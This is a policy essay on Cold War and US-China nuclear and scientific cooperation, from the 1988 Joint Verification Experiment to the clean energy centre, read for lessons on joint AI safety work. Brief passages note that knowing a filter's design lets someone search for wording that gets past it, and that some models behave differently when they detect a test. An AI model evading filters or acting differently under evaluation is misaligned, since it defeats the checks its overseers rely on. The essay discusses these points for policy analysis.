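Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in December 1987 to settle the question by experiment. In Moscow the following May, their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement for a Joint Verification Experiment, which provided for one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Both countries would measure each explosion on site. Reagan said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiment would test the techniques each side had proposed, and that he hoped it would give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of the cable.

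Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first explosion on 17 August. They brought their own instrument trailer, and the Americans ran cables down both the hole that held the bomb and the one beside it. At Semipalatinsk, American and Soviet specialists worked side by side around the container for the second bomb before a crew lowered it into the ground. The second explosion took place in September.

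The Washington Post reported that the cables in Nevada had measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the limit. The chief American negotiator insisted that the yield was clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS wrote that distant Soviet seismic stations, of the kind the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. If TASS was right, the cable measurements were 11% to 16% too high, well within the factor of 1.3 that the administration had claimed as their margin of error. The press reports suggest that the seismic method was good enough, but they don't show that the cables failed.

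Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated the explosion's yield at 118 kilotons using recordings from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres of the site. They used a formula from Nevada for a type of wave that travels through the earth's crust. Other scientists had no official figure to compare with this estimate because the US government refused to release the Soviet data.

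The Soviet Union had given the Americans the yields of its test and five earlier ones, so the US government was keeping secret from its own scientists information that the Soviets already had. According to a sworn statement by a colleague of Paine's, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said that his side had suggested publishing the yields and the Americans had declined. The former American ambassador to the talks said only that the two sides had never agreed on publication. Campaigners sued for the data, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

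Soviet scientists had meanwhile published the yields of many past tests in a journal. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent tests, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30%. Four tests are a small sample, but the comparison shows how one country can improve the other's measurements by publishing its data, even without a joint project.

Each side had better reasons to keep the bomb itself secret. An accurate cable measurement depends on where the bomb sits in its container and on the materials around it, so the host had to tell the visitors something about both. A cable that close to the bomb can also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about its design. The negotiators let the host fit the cable with equipment that blocked those signals, so the visitors learned little beyond how fast the explosion crushed the cable.

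### What the protocol changed

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty on 1 June 1990. It gave each country the right to measure the other's tests by cable or with seismic stations on the other's territory if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The experiment had shown that crews could do this on a foreign site, and negotiators used its lessons to write the rules for equipment and access. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment's success with bringing about ratification on 11 December 1990.

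The protocol defined its terms far more carefully than the AI texts of 2026 do. According to the copy in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, for instance, several explosions count as one test if they happen within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. This rule prevented either country from splitting a large test into smaller ones and claiming that each was legal.

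It is harder to say whether the experiment made the two governments less suspicious. In June 1988, two months before the Nevada explosion, the head of the US arms control agency was still telling Congress that Soviet violations were likely. In February 1990 an official report said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The exchange of data and the experiment probably contributed to this change, but US-Soviet relations were also improving in other areas.

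The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* includes recollections from scientists who took part. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures. Another Soviet participant, Evgeny Avrorin, remembered an American saying that he could no longer imagine starting a war with these people. People who enjoyed a project are not the best judges of its political effects, and physicists don't decide whether to go to war. But later cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories did grow out of these contacts.

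The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the protocol was ratified, so American crews never measured a Soviet explosion under it. The seismic stations lasted longer. American and Soviet scientists had installed the first three around the Kazakh site under a private agreement of 1986, and an official programme began in 1988. Each country hosted stations that sent data to the other. The United States had proposed a similar station in the Soviet city of Obninsk in 1979. By the time the Soviets accepted, the United States had tightened its export controls after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and could not supply the seismograph. American controls on AI chips could stop a joint AI project in the same way.

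### Locks that even an enemy should have

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons stationed with its allies in Europe, in some cases under fairly loose control. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, records that officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until there were plans to fit them with locks. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether meant for American or allied forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

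That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks at a public arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviets to hear about them and consider building their own, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have hit the United States or one of its allies. It is uncertain how much the information influenced Soviet practice, because the Soviet Union had its own ways of controlling its weapons and published little about them.

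The Americans could share the idea safely because the early locks were simple, essentially combination locks that interrupted the electrical circuit used to arm the weapon. A Soviet engineer who heard that much could design one for a Soviet bomb without seeing an American lock, and would learn nothing about how an American warhead worked. The description also didn't help anyone steal and use an American weapon, because a good lock's security depends only on keeping its code secret.

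Designers put later locks deep inside the weapon and connected them to other parts, so that a thief who tried to bypass one would disable the bomb. To explain such a lock properly, an engineer has to explain some of the weapon around it.

But even a simple lock can bring military advantages. Kennedy felt able to resume sending weapons to Europe once he had plans for locks. A government that trusts its controls may put more weapons in more places, which may not make its rival feel any safer. Something similar could happen with AI if an army or a company came to trust a method for controlling agents and used them for work it had considered too dangerous.

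### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that whether states share safety and security technology with their rivals depends on how complex the technology is. Wanting the rival to be safe is not enough, since the United States wanted this in cases where it refused to share.

A state can share a simple technology by passing on the general idea and letting the rival's engineers do the rest. Little can leak this way, so the two sides don't need to trust each other much. A written description of a complex technology leaves out too much, so engineers have to pass on what they know from practice through long conversations and often work on the same equipment. In doing so, they may reveal how their own weapons work. Ding argues that states accept this risk only when their scientists already know and trust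 each other.

The Soviet case of the early 1960s fits the first half of the theory, since the locks were simple and the Americans shared the idea with an enemy. Russia after the Cold War fits the second half. The technology had become complex by then, but scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together since 1988 and cooperated on the safety and security of warheads and nuclear material.

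The main case in which the United States refused to share its locks involved China, whose nuclear specialists showed an interest in them in the 1990s. By then, a useful explanation of the locks would have revealed much more about American weapons than McNaughton's speech did. The American and Chinese laboratories had only begun to get to know each other, and espionage accusations soon ended their contacts. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that the refusal was a mistake and that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with such locks.

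After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear weapons but reportedly withheld its lock technology. American officials worried about revealing too much, and Pakistani officials reportedly worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. Sharing a safety technology may therefore require as much trust from the recipient as from the giver. A Chinese company would have the same worry about hidden code in an American program for controlling its AI agents, and so would an American company offered a Chinese program.

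Ding's theory explains the pattern well, but he has only a handful of cases, and the United States was the giver in all of them. Politics could also explain much of the pattern. McNaughton spoke just after a crisis that had frightened both governments, the United States cooperated with Russia when Russia was poor and friendly, and it refused China as many Americans were beginning to see China as a rival.

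The Joint Verification Experiment also complicates Ding's view that trust between scientists allows governments to share complex technology. The weapons scientists of 1988 had never had a chance to work together. They met because their governments told them to, and came to trust each other afterwards. Ding could reply that measuring a bomb's yield is much less delicate than explaining how its lock works, and that the scientists needed the easier project before they could try a harder one. If so, American and Chinese officials who eventually want to share complex AI safety methods should start with a measurement problem, even if the researchers don't yet trust each other.

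### Which AI safety methods can travel on paper

The AI equivalent of McNaughton's speech would be a developer's public description of a safety method that a foreign developer could then rebuild. Quite a few methods can be shared this way, at least in part.

| Method | What a paper can explain | What requires access |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a model's parameters | Who may copy them, how many people must approve, how to log each use | The computers, to confirm that staff follow the rules |
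| Training a model to behave as intended | The procedure, the written rules for the model, the kinds of data | The trained model, to find out whether the training worked |
| Testing for hacking skill | The tasks, the tools allowed, the scoring | The ability to run the model, preferably without its safeguards |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | The general design | The filter itself, to find out what gets past it |
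| Looking inside a model for signs of deception | The mathematics and the code | The parameters, because the developer has to fit the method to each model |

Rules for guarding model parameters are the closest equivalent to the early weapon locks. Any data centre can require a second person to approve the copying of a model, and a company can recommend this rule without revealing how it trains its models. The company also benefits when its rivals take precautions, because a criminal who steals a Chinese model could use it against American hospitals. But such rules don't protect open-weight models, which include most Chinese ones.

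The methods in the last row are more like the later locks. An American researcher can publish a way of detecting deception, and a Chinese researcher can try it on an open-weight model. To test it on a company's best closed model, someone has to run it inside that company. If the result is puzzling, the two researchers would have to discuss how the company built and trained the model, and Ding expects such conversations only between people who trust each other.

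Ding's distinction applies less well to training methods, because a method that is easy to explain can still be risky to share. A description of a combination lock didn't make Soviet bombs more powerful, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is also simple to describe, greatly improves a model's capabilities. Before sharing an AI method, a government would have to ask how much it reveals about the government's own systems and how much it would improve the other country's.

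AI filters are also harder to share safely than weapon locks. People can study a good lock and still be unable to open it without the code, but most AI filters have no equivalent of the code. Someone who knows exactly how a filter works can search for wording that gets past it, so the developer may have good reason to share the general design and keep the details private.

The lessons of the 1988 experiment apply best to testing AI models. A tester who doesn't know how to get the best performance from a model will underestimate it, much as an analyst who uses the wrong site correction misjudges a bomb's yield. This skill is partly practical, and test reports seldom convey all of it. American and Chinese testers could calibrate their methods by separately testing the same open-weight model and comparing the scores. If one side measured twice as much hacking skill as the other, they could review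 their procedures to find the reason. Neither would have to reveal anything about its country's closed models. Research on verification could later extend such comparisons to models that only their developers can run.

The comparison with bombs has limits here too. Yield is a single physical quantity, and the explosion crushes the measuring cable regardless of what result the host wants. A model's hacking skill depends on the task, the tools and the time allowed, and a developer can present a weaker model than the one it uses. Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. An agreed result on an open-weight model would therefore show that the two sides measure in the same way, which the Americans and Soviets failed to establish for more than a decade. But it would reveal little about the models either country keeps on its own servers.

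## The American and Chinese nuclear laboratory exchange of the 1990s

From 1995 to 1998, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese nuclear laboratories on guarding nuclear material and related problems. The programme is the closest precedent for joint US-China research on AI security, because it involved the same two countries, and many of its scientists knew secrets that the other side wanted. It ended in 1999, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Nobody has shown publicly that any of those designs leaked through the programme.

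### How the laboratories met

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the exchange to 1978, when Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and still argues for such cooperation, so his judgements are not neutral. But he dealt with both sides for decades, and few others have described the Chinese side.

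Yang turned out to have close ties to China's weapons programme. He arranged for several Americans to see its facilities, including the Lop Nur nuclear test site. Five Americans went there in June 1990, and three of them had links to US intelligence. In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the US Energy Department refused.

Hecker wanted to know how well China guarded its plutonium and enriched uranium. The Soviet Union's recent collapse had left much of this material poorly protected there, and China had copied many parts of the Soviet system. *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch 2002) describes that system as "guards, guns, and gates". It could keep strangers out, but it relied on the loyalty of the staff, and many facilities probably could not measure their stocks well enough to notice an employee stealing a little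 at a time. Chinese officials reportedly told Americans that China's leaders had feared losing control of the nuclear arsenal during the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

The Chinese scientists expected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, so they wanted to learn how to maintain warheads without testing them. They also wanted to work with Americans on basic physics. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Hecker found his hosts remarkably open, but he didn't know at the time that they conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur that same week.

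### What Washington allowed

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China in support of American arms control policy. He suggested starting with arms control and nuclear nonproliferation, and adding other subjects case by case. These contacts became the U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program.

The American participants were the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Their main Chinese partners were the weapons academy, including its Beijing institute, which does warhead calculations, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which does civilian research. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests discussed possible projects informally with the Americans, but as of June 1998 the Chinese military had not allowed it to join.

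Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's projects with China, explains the programme's rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Both sides called the programme unofficial, and no government officials joined the exchanges. However, a group from six American agencies, chaired by the State Department, gave policy guidance and reviewed the results. A committee at the weapons academy approved the Chinese side's activities. Each country paid its own costs, so the United States sent no money to China, although it did send money to Russia under a much larger programme.

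The largest of the three main areas of permitted work was protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The second was export control, the rules that stop companies from selling equipment that could help another country build a bomb. In August 1997, 18 scientists from Mianyang travelled 28 hours to a workshop in Beijing, where Americans explained how weapons scientists advise their government on such rules. China's government issued new regulations on nuclear exports the same week. One of the academy's representatives concluded that the academy should advise China's government in a similar way, since its staff knew which technologies mattered and "the government has to listen to us". This was one of the programme's better results, because it gave specialists in China a reason to argue for tighter controls themselves.

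The third area was checking compliance with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. Livermore, Los Alamos and the Beijing institute compared methods for using radioactive particles in the air to estimate the location and size of the release. They used sample problems and Chinese weather data, so neither side had to discuss a real test.

A second verification project failed. The Americans proposed that each country analyse seismic waves from mining in its own territory, so that monitors would be less likely to mistake a mine blast for a bomb. The weapons academy said this was outside its work, and the institute that had run China's nuclear tests worried that the data could help outsiders calculate the power of past explosions. Its concern was reasonable, because the mining data could have helped the Americans correct for the effect of local rock on seismic waves, which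 they had struggled to do for Soviet tests.

Hecker had hoped to begin with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust, and move on later to more sensitive subjects such as warhead safety. He and his colleagues suspected that a Chinese warhead could produce a nuclear explosion if an accident detonated its conventional explosives at a single point. Washington kept warhead safety out of the programme, just as it had refused to share its weapon locks. This reduced the risk of revealing American designs, but also ruled out some work that might have prevented the worst accidents.

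The narrow scope made the programme less attractive to the Chinese weapons scientists as well. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. Joint AI research could have the same problem if officials restrict it to subjects that few of either side's best researchers work on.

### The demonstration in Beijing

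The programme's main project was a model storage site for nuclear material, which the two sides opened at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, just outside Beijing, in the summer of 1998. They had spent more than two years preparing it. At a workshop in January 1996 each side described how it protected its material. In the spring of 1997 Sandia taught a two-week course in Beijing on designing security for a nuclear site, and in 1998 it held another workshop on measuring and tracking material. Scientists from the academy, Los Alamos and Sandia visited each other to write the specifications and shared a website for the work.

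China provided the building, the security fence, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The United States provided most of the rest, including the sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and the accounting software. The equipment, which Busch lists, could help guards or accountants detect a theft at several stages.

1. Anyone who wanted to enter had to get past locks with a code, magnetic card readers and a device that recognised the shape of a person's hand. A stolen card alone would therefore not be enough.
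2. Motion detectors and a remote camera watched for people who were somewhere they shouldn't be.
3. Detectors for metal and radiation screened people at the doors. The two complement each other, since a thief can hide radiation by wrapping the material in lead, but the metal detector may then find the lead.
4. Each container had a bar code, so that staff could keep track of it, and a seal that showed whether anyone had opened it.
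5. Instruments measured the gamma rays and neutrons coming from a container. From these, staff could work out what was inside and roughly how much, without opening it. They could then compare the result with the written record.

The last step was particularly useful because it did not depend on trusting the staff or their paperwork, so it could expose a theft by someone with a valid card and a good reason to be in the room. Like the early weapon locks, the equipment was also fairly safe to share, because it revealed nothing about American warheads.

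Chinese government and industry officials watched the demonstration over a week. But it took place in a single vault-type room at a civilian institute and protected none of the sites where China kept its weapons. The two sides were discussing a prototype at a working nuclear site when the programme stopped. Busch concludes that the programme ended before it could significantly improve China's nuclear security.

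Prindle reports two less visible results. The laboratories compiled an American-Chinese glossary of terms for protecting nuclear material, much like the shared vocabulary that some experts now want for AI risks. The American participants also gained an unusual understanding of China's nuclear complex and passed it on to officials in Washington, which a Chinese security officer might well have considered spying.

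### What the Cox committee alleged

The House committee, chaired by the Republican congressman Christopher Cox, began work in 1998 to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles by launching satellites on Chinese rockets. That October, it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories.

It did so because of an older case. In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles, and had information on six other American warheads. The committee concluded in its classified report of January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use elements of it in its next generation of missiles.

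On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory, had been fired. Prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an insecure computer, but never with giving any to China. He spent months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. But Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were very serious. The newspaper later admitted it had not been sceptical enough of its government sources.

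In an assessment that Michael May edited in 1999, scholars at Stanford University found some of the report's important facts wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted. They also objected that the committee had made sweeping claims without enough evidence for readers to judge how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999, took a position between the two. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up China's weapons work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. The critics therefore mainly disagreed with the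 committee about what China had gained from spying, not about whether it had spied.

### Whether the exchange leaked secrets

*Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a report from Livermore, disputes the committee's suggestion that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without controls, and argues that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Prindle's description of the oversight, written before the scandal, supports this. Busch writes that investigators cleared the programme of any part in the espionage, but his only source is an unnamed official at an American laboratory. All this evidence comes from the laboratories, which had an interest in defending themselves.

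The dates are more convincing. The man walked into the CIA office in 1995, the year the two sides first met to discuss protecting nuclear material. Their workshops and joint projects came later, so the designs he revealed almost certainly didn't leak through them. The designs could have leaked through earlier contacts between the laboratories, which went back to 1978, or in some other way. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

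An exchange can also help a rival even if no secrets leak, and security rules that protect classified documents can't prevent this. Hecker believes that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular designs. They wanted to know, for example, how the laboratories attracted good scientists and combined experiments with computer models. China later rebuilt its weapons academy partly on the American pattern.

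This is a stronger objection to the exchange than the charge that it leaked designs, but it is easy to exaggerate. The joint programme dealt with locks, seals and export rules. Chinese scientists had many other ways to learn how American laboratories worked, including published papers and years of study at American universities. Their academy also began working with Russian weapons laboratories in the early 1990s, and according to Hecker that cooperation continues. Ending the American programme therefore did little to hold China back.

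### Why it could not restart

After the committee's report, Congress and American agencies strongly discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and the laboratories' planned visits did not take place. The Chinese government broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The exchange ended because of a suspicion that arose outside it, and its record was not enough to dispel that suspicion.

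The American public had heard that China stole secrets from the weapons laboratories. Anyone who believed this must have found it absurd that the same laboratories were inviting Chinese weapons scientists to visit. The people who could explain the controls on these visits mostly worked at the laboratories, so sceptics had little reason to believe them. An official who approved the next visit would have been blamed for any later leak and received little credit if there was none. Today's accusations of espionage and model copying could endanger a joint AI project in the same way, even if its members had no part in either.

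Close scrutiny of the programme was reasonable after a real case of espionage. The Jeremiah panel recommended a separate assessment of the laboratories' foreign contacts that would also consider their value for safety and for preventing proliferation. Hecker says the government ignored this advice. If the two governments had agreed beforehand that an outside body would review the programme after any espionage accusation, officials might have had an alternative to ending it.

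The accusation also did damage in China. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation, but that General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, needed a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the head of the agency responsible for the American weapons laboratories, tried to get permission to write the letter. Bush administration officials would accept "legal", but rejected "beneficial" because of what the Cox committee had implied.

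Brooks thought the Chinese should look to the future. Hu told Hecker that Qian would not give in because many people in China had believed the American accusation. Even friends and relatives of the scientists honoured for building China's bomb now suspected them of copying it. The government tried to restore the scientists' reputation with a ceremony and medals. Barack Obama supported resuming the exchanges when he ran for president in 2008, but his administration did not write the sentence either.

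In early 1998, American officials could probably have easily written a statement saying that the laboratory exchange was useful. The partners in a joint AI security project might do well to sign such a statement every year while relations are good. It wouldn't protect them from a scandal, but it would make it harder for a later government to deny that its predecessor had found the work useful.

### What resumed on the civilian side

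Cooperation on nuclear security resumed, but mainly with China's civilian institutions. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes the work that followed under a 1997 agreement on the peaceful use of nuclear technology. In October 2005 the two countries held another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which cost $6 million according to TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). Brooks told reporters that as far as he knew it was the first of its kind in China, although the laboratories had held a similar one there seven years earlier. Hecker recalls that his Chinese partners had been told to stop using the term "lab-to-lab".

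Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near the venues. They also worked on detecting such material in shipping containers and on training Chinese inspectors. *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the first decade of this work. Six of its ten authors worked for Chinese institutions. Its title is roughly the statement General Qian had wanted, though about the civilian programme.

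The largest project was a nuclear security centre in Beijing. According to Pacific Forum, Presidents Hu Jintao and Obama announced it in 2010. In January 2011, their governments signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*, affirming that cooperation on nuclear security "would benefit both countries". The memorandum was easier to sign than Qian's letter because it contained no claim about the 1990s. The centre opened on 18 March 2016, with training and equipment-testing facilities based largely on Sandia's.

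The two countries also worked on converting small research reactors from weapons-grade uranium to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. 1619 Education describes physicists from the China Institute of Atomic Energy restarting a reactor in Ghana with the new fuel after a ten-year effort. Such projects have an advantage over protecting a rival's weapons sites because they remove dangerous material from a third country and neither partner has to open its own military facilities.

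In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang called for the laboratories to resume their exchange, beginning with less sensitive work (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, 2014). Busch had made a similar proposal in 2002, but he saw its main weakness. Such a programme would reach military sites last, and those sites probably hold most of China's bomb-usable material. Hecker believes that the military sites benefited indirectly from the 1990s exchange, because Chinese civilian specialists passed on what they had learned. But he admits that Americans can't be sure how much the military adopted, since they lost their direct contacts in 1999.

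Civilian cooperation can draw the same kind of suspicion. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of failing to secure its research and of allowing collaborations that help China's military. Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox report.

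## The US-China Clean Energy Research Center and the rules for joint science

In November 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center, where American and Chinese teams would work together on cleaner coal plants, cars and buildings. Its subject worried security officials much less than nuclear weapons did. Its main problem was that companies feared their partners would become competitors. A joint AI project would face the same fear, along with export and data rules that matter little to research on energy-efficient buildings.

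### How the centre worked

The centre was spread across universities, government laboratories and companies in both countries, with no building of its own. These organisations formed three consortia, on coal, vehicles and buildings, each led by one American and one Chinese institution. When the governments extended the programme to 2020, they added a consortium on water and energy and planned another on trucks. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and Tsinghua University in Beijing led the vehicle work in this second phase, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* records.

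Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University, who has studied the centre most closely, counted 88 projects and about 1,100 researchers in her 2014 testimony to a congressional commission, *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*. Among the companies involved, Dow and 3M tested materials for sealing buildings in Beijing, and Ford worked with the University of Michigan on a hybrid pickup truck. The large power companies Duke Energy and China's Huaneng took part in the coal research.

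The three consortia had a budget of $150 million over five years, according to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *CERC Annual Report 2013–2014* (2014). Each government paid only its own researchers. The two countries were to contribute equally, with half the money coming from companies and other partners. But Huei Peng, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told the commission that American universities and companies matched the Energy Department's $2.5 million a year for the vehicle work, while the Chinese companies offered advice and help in kind but no money.

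### Who owned an invention

American and Chinese lawyers negotiated for months over a Technology Management Plan, which officials signed in September 2011. Everyone who joined a consortium had to accept it. The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Researchers' Guide to Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer* (2016) explains how the plan worked. Suppose an American company brought a battery sensor to a project with a Chinese university.

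| Invention | Owner | What the partner in the other country could get |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor, which the company had before the project | The company | Nothing, unless the company chose to license it |
| A battery casing that the Chinese team invented alone in a jointly funded project | The Chinese university, as the inventors' employer | Negotiations in good faith over a non-exclusive licence |
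| The same casing, if only China had funded the project | The Chinese university | A licence for research only, and none for trade secrets |
| A charger that both teams invented together | Both employers | The right to use it at home, with other markets left to agreement |

Lawyers call the sensor "background" intellectual property. If the Chinese team improved it during the project, the university owned the improvement unless the partners had agreed otherwise. The university would usually still need the company's permission to sell the improved sensor. A contract that gave the company the rights to any improvement could conflict with Chinese competition law. The guide therefore advised partners to describe their background property in writing before they started, and to keep notebooks showing what they had added to it.

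Partners in a dispute were to negotiate first and then go to international arbitration under United Nations rules. Lewis notes that research agreements rarely provide for such arbitration and usually leave disputes to national courts.

The plan did not override each government's existing rights. The US government does not have to pay to use inventions it has funded. The Chinese government can let other organisations use a state university's patent, for a royalty, if it considers the invention important enough to the nation. A maker of window sealant can probably accept both rules, but a company with a valuable method for controlling AI agents would want to know whether the other country's army could use it.

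### What the partners shared and what they kept

*U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 26 patent applications, 13 invention disclosures (confidential descriptions that usually precede a patent application) and 15 products by the end of 2015. These results are hard to judge because the Energy Department had set no targets for its main measures. The counts are also doubtful, because the centre's own report lists 33 disclosures by 2014 from the vehicle consortium alone, 21 in the United States and 12 in China. The centre and the auditors may have counted different things.

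For a study of cooperation, it is especially important to know who made the inventions. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, found that very little of the Center's new intellectual property came from work that Americans and Chinese had done together. The Center could therefore report inventions from "joint" projects even though the two sides had mostly made them separately.

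American participants shared background property with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Several of the seven companies the auditors asked about this considered it risky to share with a possible competitor from any country, and three also doubted that Chinese courts would protect them. The two companies from the vehicle consortium said they would not share such property in any joint research of this kind.

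But the companies didn't blame the plan. Eight of the 12 organisations that discussed it with the auditors had found it helpful, and one used it to persuade a Chinese company to accept a non-exclusive licence, which let the American side license the same technology to others in China. However, Lewis found that few participants had tested whether anyone could enforce the plan. She also warned that researchers without legal training tend to avoid negotiating over intellectual property, even if that means giving up a valuable project. A good contract therefore helps only if someone at the university is willing to explain it to them.

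Companies that kept their best technology at home still had reasons to take part. Almost all the American companies told Lewis that government backing gave them leverage to get demonstration projects in China approved. Many invested far more of their own money than the government gave them.

The partners were much more willing to share measurements. Testing a battery over its whole life means discharging many batteries repeatedly, which takes months or years. Some American and Chinese organisations in the vehicle consortium saved months of work by exchanging their test data, and neither side had to explain how it made its batteries.

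Duke Energy and Huaneng shared cost data, which companies usually guard. Huaneng reported that it could capture a tonne of carbon dioxide at a power station near Shanghai for about $30, excluding compression and transport. Duke was considering a similar system in Indiana. Both companies gave their figures to researchers at the Livermore laboratory, who modelled the two plants and estimated that capture would cost $60 to $68 a tonne in Indiana. Most of the difference seemed to come from the cost of capital. Without the data, an American engineer might not have believed Huaneng's figure.

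Like the carmakers, AI developers will probably keep their most valuable methods to themselves. It would be better to ask them for test results, though a model's score for hacking skill is more sensitive than a measurement of a battery's lifespan.

Energy and State Department officials told the auditors that this programme and a related climate working group had built trust between the two countries that helped make possible the presidents' joint climate announcement of November 2014. The officials could not measure this effect and were defending their own programmes, and both presidents also had other reasons to want a climate agreement. Still, the claim is plausible, and it suggests that research can build confidence even when the partners share little of their technology.

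### The science agreement after 2024

The centre's founding document drew on an agreement that President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes the 1979 agreement as part of an American effort to counter the Soviet Union by building ties with China. A president can renew the agreement without a vote because it is not a treaty that needs the Senate's consent.

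The two countries usually renewed their science and technology agreement every five years. In August 2023, however, the Biden administration agreed to extend it by only six months, and in February 2024 by another six, as Han and Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. On 13 December 2024 the governments signed a new version in Beijing. It runs for five years from 27 August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

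The new version covers much less. McKenzie (2024), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, wrote that it allows only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. It also has new rules on protecting researchers, transparency and comparable access to each other's data. A State Department official, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), said it covers cooperation between the two governments on subjects such as earthquake sensor data. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, lists climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air quality among the permitted fields, and AI, semiconductors and quantum computing as excluded.

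The White House's February 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes methods for improving AI safety and security, which weakens the argument that a safety test doesn't "develop" AI. An American agency that wanted to set up an AI safety centre like the clean energy one would therefore probably need a separate agreement. The presidents are free to make one, and the AI dialogue would be an obvious place to negotiate it.

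The exclusion applies to what the governments do under the agreement, so it does not forbid an American professor from writing an AI paper with a Chinese colleague. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the agreement's official approval also encouraged universities and laboratories to cooperate outside government programmes. The exclusion removes some political cover, because a university administrator who is unsure about an AI project can no longer cite that approval.

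### How often Americans and Chinese publish together

Joint AI research has been common for years without a government programme. American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together over a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University figures in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

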